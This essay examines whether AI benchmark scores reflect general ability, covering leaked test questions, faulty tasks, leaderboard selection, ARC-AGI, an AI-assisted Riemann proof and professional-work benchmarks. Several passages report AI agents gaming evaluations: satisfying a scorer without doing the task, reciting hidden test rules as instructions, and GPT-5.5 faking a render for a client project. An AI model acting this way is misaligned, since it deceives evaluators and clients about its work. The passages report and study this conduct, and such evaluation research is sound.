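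Contamination also varies greatly between developers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares four base models, which have learned from text but have not been trained further as assistants. After answering one benchmark question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next questions and their answers, none of which the researchers had shown it. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers then rescored each model, giving no credit for any question it had reproduced. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3, so a model can score well on these tests with little sign of leaked questions.

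### Faulty tasks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair problems from an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the cause was the models or the remaining problems. At least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the benchmark's other 362 problems.

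The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task was to make a tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description didn't mention, and many correct solutions failed as a result. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for features missing from the description.

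Such tests understate ability, since a model can fix the bug and still fail. They also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software, and a better programmer without that memory would probably have failed.

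OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Many of the tests were too strict, but some were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

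Whether broken tasks raise or lower a score depends on how many of them a model passes. Suppose that 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and a model scores 65%. If the broken tasks are unsolvable, all 65 points come from the 70% of tasks that are valid, and the model has solved 65/70, or 93%, of those. It is much closer to mastering the valid tasks than its score suggests. If the broken tasks instead have lax tests and the model passes every one, only 35 of its points come from valid tasks, and it has solved just 50% of them. In general:

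score on valid tasks = (S − b × q) / (1 − b)

Here S is the reported score, b is the share of tasks that are broken, and q is the share of broken tasks that the model passes. If q is unknown, the model could have solved anywhere from 50% to 93% of the valid tasks.

The same formula shows that broken tasks cannot explain the rise in the top score on SWE-bench Pro, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of those, through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory, because the valid tasks make up only 70% of the total. Its score on the valid tasks lies between 72% and 100%, while the earlier top score corresponds to at most 33% of them. Performance on valid tasks therefore more than doubled even in the least favourable case. Contamination could still account for part of the rise, though OpenAI's February audit found less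 of it on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

Mathematics benchmarks have errors too. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems in FrontierMath and removed another 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That is 42% of the original set, which expert mathematicians had written and checked. The corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to a repost of Epoch's announcement in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had therefore mostly understated the models' ability, because a model that solves a problem gets no credit when the answer key is wrong.

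### Selective reporting

Even a sound test can mislead if companies publish only their best results. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could publish the rating of whichever did best. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Sayash Kapoor is also a co-author.

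A measured rating is partly luck, because it depends on a limited number of votes. The highest of 27 ratings has probably benefited from good luck, so it will tend to overstate the model's quality. To show the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two ratings' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher rating is taking advantage of that noise. Arena's stronger point is that the effect is small. It estimates that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of the time.

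Choosing between versions that really differ can matter more. Two versions of another Cohere model received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena thinks it is good if its tests help companies find their best model, but this defence works only if the company then releases that model. The software developer Simon Willison recounts on his blog that Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one that had topped the leaderboard. The leaderboard's policy of September 2025, published under the name LMArena, still allows companies to test several versions privately. If the votes behind a rating came in before the model's release, the policy marks the rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

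In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts similar to the leaderboard's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that training aimed at one kind of test can greatly improve results on that kind of test while improving others very little.

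*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes more broadly from this audit that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions. That may be true, but the audit can't establish it, because Singh and colleagues mainly studied how companies and organisers handle the tests and did not study what makes people vote for an answer.

### Agents that satisfy the scorer

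An agent can also pass a test by satisfying the program that scores it without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in some of METR's runs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a subtler case, which Schaeffer and Räuker found in 2026 when they studied the agent Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks. In 23% of its attempts, the agent stated rules from the hidden tests as if they had been part of its instructions. Its predecessor never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the agent still followed the rule instead of the new instructions.

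A smaller replication found signs of the same behaviour in a related model on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the predecessor. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be false positives. Where the behaviour is real, a pass is poor evidence that the agent would do the job for a user whose requirements differ from those in the test.

### What survives an audit

An audit can show that a score is unreliable without showing that the model lacks the ability being tested. ERNIE's score on HumanEval fell from 100% to 3.7% when the researchers gave it no credit for the problems it had reproduced. The model might have solved those problems even if it hadn't seen them before, so the 3.7% doesn't measure how many short programming problems it can solve. Measuring that requires a different test.

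People who hold the general reading reply that designers have already written many different tests, and that models soon did well on those too. If high scores came mainly from leaked questions and faulty tasks, progress should have stalled on tests that were new, private and corrected. FrontierMath is the best example of a test where it did not. Mathematicians wrote its problems specially, and Epoch has published only 12 of them and corrected the errors, yet the hardest tier is saturated. However, OpenAI, whose model achieved that result, paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Chen and colleagues' results on newer coding problems also fit this reply, because disguising the problems did not reduce the models' pass rates.

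The reply is convincing against the claim that models mostly recite answers. It is weaker against the narrow reading, which requires no leak, because keeping a test's questions secret does not prevent training on similar problems, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls "benchmaxxing".

One way to look for benchmaxxing is to change familiar tasks slightly. The same researchers ran two agents on 89 coding tasks and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. The pass rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The altered tasks may also have been harder, and this comparison had no control like the one Chen and colleagues used. Even if added difficulty caused none of the drop, both agents still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks. The results suggest that training aimed at a benchmark can account for some of a high score,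 but they don't suggest that it accounts for most of it. Small changes to familiar tasks are also a fairly easy test of generality, since most of what the agents learned from the originals still applies.

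## Performance on unfamiliar problems

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

A harder test of generality is to give a system problems that it has had no chance to practise. François Chollet argued for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He considered skill at a task weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or giving the system a huge amount of training on it. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. People get good at the game in a few thousand hours, so they learn far more from each hour.

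Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test situations differ from that practice. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, but one needed half as much prior knowledge and practice, it counts as twice as intelligent. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so the formula is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests. A good test should use tasks that are new to everyone who takes it and require only knowledge that everyone has.

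### What the ARC-AGI puzzles ask

Chollet built ARC-AGI-1 on those principles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In one training puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second has the same lines, but the cells inside any closed loop are yellow. The puzzles require only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions should not help.

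ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but combines several rules in one puzzle, or makes a rule depend on context. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid and has a few possible actions but no instructions, and must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

| Version | Release | Human results | First AI results | Later AI results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | average of 64% | GPT-3, 0% (2020) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% (February 2026) |
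| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | average of about 60%; at least two people solved every puzzle | below 5% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 85% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | people solved every game | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% (September 2026) |

The human average for ARC-AGI-1 comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested about 1,700 people on the public puzzles. The other figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests.

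Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose for years. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although it was vastly larger than GPT-3. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76%, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computing power. Training models to reason at length enabled them to solve most of the puzzles, which making them larger had not done.

The puzzles have also become more familiar to the models. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on most of the public training puzzles, which the rules allow. ARC-AGI represents each colour by a digit, such as 3 for green, and ARC Prize's prompts contain only the digits, without mentioning colours or the name of the test. Yet in its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the right colours in its written reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of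 ARC material. The model had therefore seen many puzzles like the hidden test puzzles, though not necessarily the hidden ones themselves.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and, only weeks later, 0.5% on the grid games of ARC-AGI-3. Its skill at the puzzles evidently did not carry over to the games, as the narrow reading predicts. The scoring rule exaggerates the failure, though. For each level, ARC Prize divides a baseline number of actions, taken from people playing for the first time, by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A model could therefore finish many levels inefficiently and still score close to zero.

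Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. If Astra finished every level with equal efficiency, that score would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human baseline. Developers may have improved their models' general ability to explore and learn, or trained them on many similar games. Companies publish too little about their training to settle this. Chollet's formula divides by experience, and nobody outside the company knows how much relevant experience a commercial language model has had.

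### Two scores on one day

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with the harness that used OpenAI-designed features to keep its reasoning between moves. Keeping that reasoning matters because an agent has to form, test and revise a theory of each game's rules. With the standard harness, Astra had to rebuild its theory after every move.

The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing companies' models, while the 99.9% score measures what Astra can do with OpenAI's software. The Next Web objected in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that the higher score reflects the software, which does supply some of the memory needed to learn a game. But people remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with human players. Neither score measures learning that lasts after the game ends, the ability for which Hendrycks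 and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unlike the ARC games, whose inventors knew the answers, an unsolved mathematical problem has no known answer that could have leaked into the training data.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. In September, OpenAI said its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on a fluid. Navier–Stokes is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The effort used 10,000 AI systems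 and cost $15 million, according to a Guardian report cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own papers on equations of this kind.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model solved 90 of the top 500 open problems, according to Mowshowitz, using an average of about three hours of computing per question. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Most of the top 500 problems remained open at that computing budget, and the solved ones may have been those that suited AI.

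One result in the October release concerned the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 while studying prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers grow. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million. A smooth formula approximates the count of primes, and its accuracy depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all of the function's zeros lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

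In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised a long-standing lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The result came from a request to prove the full Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. OpenAI's October result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur.

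### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Instead of a paper, he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every broader version mathematicians have proposed.

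Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several checkers by different programmers accepted the exported proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland found that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms. A mistake would now require unnoticed bugs in all of these programs.

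Understanding the proof has taken longer. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he later said was a joke. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to produce two versions of the proof in code, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the compact version and drafted a 265-page explanation, with help from three AI systems, but several of its steps still lacked readable proofs. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

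The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute had not yet decided about the prize in early December. The delay follows from these rules and doesn't indicate doubt about the proof's logic.

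Establishing who did what is much harder. The main source is Alpöge's own four-page note. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's new proof, from 1969, of a similar statement in a simpler setting. His method counts solutions by building a function that vanishes many times at each one. Showing this takes calculus, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

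Alpöge writes that he set out to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified version of the problem, and found the corresponding situation in the real one. A chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts would replace the repeated vanishing. Claude then proposed using about √X steps in the chain for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge says there were tens of such contributions and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks.

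Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admits in a footnote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, which relies on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Steven Strogatz of Cornell thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore, and compared him to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Both comments appear in a press report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

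Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and he announced the proof around the time of the company's stock market debut. But he also had strong personal reasons to claim more of the credit for solving the most famous problem in his field, and he gave much of it away. He is probably right that neither he nor Claude would have found this proof alone in those six weeks. We can't tell from his account how well Claude would have done with a less expert partner, and the announcement didn't specify which version of Claude he used.

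A person may also have proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI on a different approach for almost twelve years, and an incomplete draft of over 900 pages appeared on the same day. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the draft credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it is not fit for submission. If the proof holds up, human mathematicians could also prove the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's advantage was largely speed.

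### Why verifiable tasks improve fastest

Systems that contribute to such a proof still struggle with tasks that most people find easier. The leading explanation is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a computer can easily check.

The best public description of the method comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

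advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training strengthens the steps that led to the correct answers and slightly weakens the rest. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so developers need problems that it can already solve some of the time. In DeepSeek's experiment, the method raised a model's average score on a mathematics competition for American school students from 15.6% to 71.0% without showing it any worked solutions.

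No program can check a wedding plan or an essay in this way. Developers can train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, but the first model may learn to exploit the second model's mistakes, so DeepSeek avoided that kind of reward in this experiment. Lean's proof checker, by contrast, is almost impossible to fool, can check millions of attempts without a person, and can confirm each small step before the whole proof exists.

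Easy verification could explain the order in which abilities have improved, but mathematics and programming also have a great deal of clear written material to learn from, and AI companies employ many people who care about them. Verifiability makes rapid improvement possible once developers can train on a kind of task, but it doesn't make a model good at the task before then. Models scored close to zero at first on ARC-AGI-3, even though software can score its games as easily as a proof.

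### Whether training in one field improves others

Several groups have trained models in one field and tested them in others, but most of these models are small and old by late-2026 standards.

Including computer code in a model's initial training seems to improve its performance on tasks other than programming. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, trained models with and without code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, in relative terms. These gains were much smaller than the gain in programming itself, which improved twelvefold.

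The method used in later training strongly affects whether a model's gains in one field carry over to others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning and found that most gains in mathematics did not carry over to other fields. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. The version trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at other tasks, while the version trained by reinforcement learning improved at mathematics and at several other kinds of task.

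Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a limit to this effect in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. They applied reinforcement learning in six fields. Models improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, even when the training came from other fields. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only with training in those same fields.

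It is plausible that reinforcement learning in one field teaches habits, such as checking a step or trying another approach, that help wherever the model already has the relevant knowledge but don't make up for missing knowledge. If so, both readings are partly right, and a model's generality depends heavily on the breadth of its initial training. It is unclear whether the same limit applies to the far larger training runs of 2026, though the companies could find out more easily than anyone else.

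### Creativity and distant connections

Four months before the Riemann proof, Narayanan argued in a keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), that AI remains much better at verifiable tasks than at others, and that creativity is "the epitome of an unverifiable task". He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas such as Erdős problems. But great scientific discoveries often connect fields that seemed unrelated, and he thought language models were nowhere close to making such connections.

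He offered some hypotheses about the reasons and asked for experiments to test them. Drawing on Chollet, he suggested that people build their ideas from a few "atoms of meaning", which they can recombine very efficiently, perhaps because limited memory forces them to. He also suggested that people improve how they represent a problem while they work on it, so they can sleep on it and do better the next day, and that current AI systems cannot do this.

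The later mathematical results are strong evidence against the claim about connections, though they are not a controlled experiment. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that proving the Riemann Hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had "toyed with" but had not put together. Combining familiar ideas this way is close to what Narayanan meant by a surprising connection. At first glance, Keating thought the Riemann proof took a completely different approach, and he found it "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

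Narayanan could reply that Alpöge made the decisive connection, since Alpöge says he chose the two ideas and found where to apply them. Narayanan could add that Claude may have succeeded by trying enormous numbers of possibilities. The first version of the proof was later cut by 99.6%, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, and that much unnecessary material would fit a broad search better than a flash of insight. Both replies have some force. But Alpöge credits Claude with ideas that astonished him, and people also try many bad ideas before finding a good one. "Nowhere close" is no longer a reasonable description of what AI can do in mathematics.

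His distinction between verifiable and unverifiable tasks also needs refining. Nobody can score the creativity of a single idea, but if a mathematical idea leads to a proof, training can reward the proof and strengthen whatever led to it. Creativity can therefore be trained wherever its final product is easy to check. In a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, Tao said he wants his colleagues to care less about who proves a result first and more about finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". Training a model to do that is harder, because software can verify that a proof is valid, but which proof is the right one depends on what people find illuminating.

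A correct proof neither supports nor undermines Narayanan's suggestions about how people think, because it doesn't show whether Claude used compact, recombinable ideas or something quite different. It also doesn't show that Claude's own understanding improved over the six weeks. A growing library of checked results could have served as an outside memory, with Alpöge deciding each day what to try next.

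### New problems and new kinds of problem

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", a move AlphaGo played in 2016 that no expert expected and that helped it beat one of the world's best Go players. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the case for generality because AlphaGo could only play Go, even though the move was arguably creative.

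For those who think AI is progressing toward general intelligence, the proof is the best evidence so far. Nobody could have trained Claude on the solution, and the proof drew on many parts of number theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of dangerous AI, adds that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch, so AI was not just solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy.

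All of that is consistent with the narrow reading. A new problem can still be of a familiar kind, and current training methods are best suited to proving theorems in a language that a computer can check. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Even Yudkowsky's warning is that these methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That includes much of programming and, he fears, much of the work of improving AI. It excludes any job in which people disagree about what a good result would be, or find out only years later whether the result was good.

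## Realistic work and reliability

### Work samples from 44 occupations

Software can't grade most office work, so testing AI on it usually means paying people to judge the results. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The company started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks for 44 occupations, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

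For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models and human experts. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, which gave graders a clue to who had done the work. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

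Scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count ties as successes. GPT-5.2 Pro's earlier score of 74% was 60% wins and 14% ties. At that tie rate, two equally good experts would each score 57%, not 50%. GPT-5.5 is far above that level, and graders now usually prefer its work or see no difference.

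This doesn't mean GPT-5.5 could do 85% of these jobs. GDPval leaves out work that requires talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. The prompt also explains the whole task, whereas employees often have to work out what their manager wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the models did worse. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing work is, so a report slightly worse than the expert's counts the same as one with invented figures.

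Some early failures had simple causes. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A prompt telling the model to check its work, partly by looking at images of the finished pages, removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. GPT-5 could produce better documents than its first score reflected, but did not reliably check them unless told to.

### Whole freelance projects

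*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, the RLI, made up of 240 real projects instead of new tasks written by experts. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed it together. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The benchmark excludes projects that required physical labour, teamwork or conversations with the client. It includes work in architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The projects took the original freelancers a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and half of the projects cost $200 or less.

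An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. Manus would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. That share, 1.2%, is lower than its success rate because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

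Many of the failures were obvious. About 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and some had several of these faults. In one kind of failure, a video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every deliverable fails. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well graders can judge borderline work, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become more complex. They also rechecked every deliverable the graders had accepted, which is a better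 safeguard than a high agreement rate.

Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* report 16.1% for Fable 5.

Part of this rise came from a better test setup. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Better models must also have contributed, because Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the organisers had extended the time limit and installed more software. Fable 5 then scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in a similar setup, though its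 spending limit was $150 per project instead of $50.

The organisers also tried to replace the human graders with an AI agent. They adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched the human graders' rate on four earlier systems, then used it on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human graders passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a bathroom render that did not match its crude 3D model, which a grader would notice only by opening the model. The automatic grader still ranked the systems in roughly the right order, but its scores would have greatly exaggerated how much freelance work AI could do.

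### Why the two benchmarks disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
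| Later score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

Missing context can't explain the gap between the GDPval and RLI scores. GDPval supplies all the context a model needs, and Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that RLI does too. Its briefs and files are supposed to contain everything necessary, and the agent never has to ask the client a question.

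Brand and Burnham attribute the gap partly to the longer projects in RLI. That was reasonable in February, but in July the Center for AI Safety published contrary evidence that a model's success rate on RLI does not fall as the time a human needs increases. Agents still fail at some jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon therefore can't summarise performance on this kind of work.

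The kind of output is a better explanation. Models are usually better with text than with images, sound or 3D objects, and RLI's selection process favoured visual work because graders had to inspect it in a web browser. The tools made the difference larger. For example, the agents worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop, so they had to use less capable programs. The standards also differed. A GDPval grader picks the better of two pieces of work, while an RLI grader decides whether a client would accept the AI's version.

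The gap is therefore mainly an example of uneven abilities. A model that can write an expert-level report may be unable to produce an acceptable floor plan, even though both are ordinary professional work. Still, RLI's rising score is some of the better evidence that AI is becoming more general, because the organisers keep 230 of the 240 projects private and the projects are much more varied than the coding and mathematics that training has concentrated on. However, developers could still train their models on similar design work, and a score of 15.8% leaves most of the projects unfinished.

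### Messier tasks

Both benchmarks give the agent a tidy set of files. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, instead puts the agent in a cluttered file system with duplicates, half-finished work and documents about unrelated clients. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each takes people only about two hours, but Brand and Burnham report a best score of 30% in February, far below the scores on GDPval. The clutter probably contributed to the low score, though the designers had also revised the tasks to make them hard for AI.

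Newer models still fail more than half the tasks on some tests of professional work. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests long workflows from 55 sub-industries, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the share of objectives an agent completes in simulated office software without breaking any rules, which is closer to what an employer wants. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 led with just under 49%. These results show that GDPval's 85% is unusually high, but their similarity doesn't reveal a common limit, because the tests have different tasks and scoring rules.

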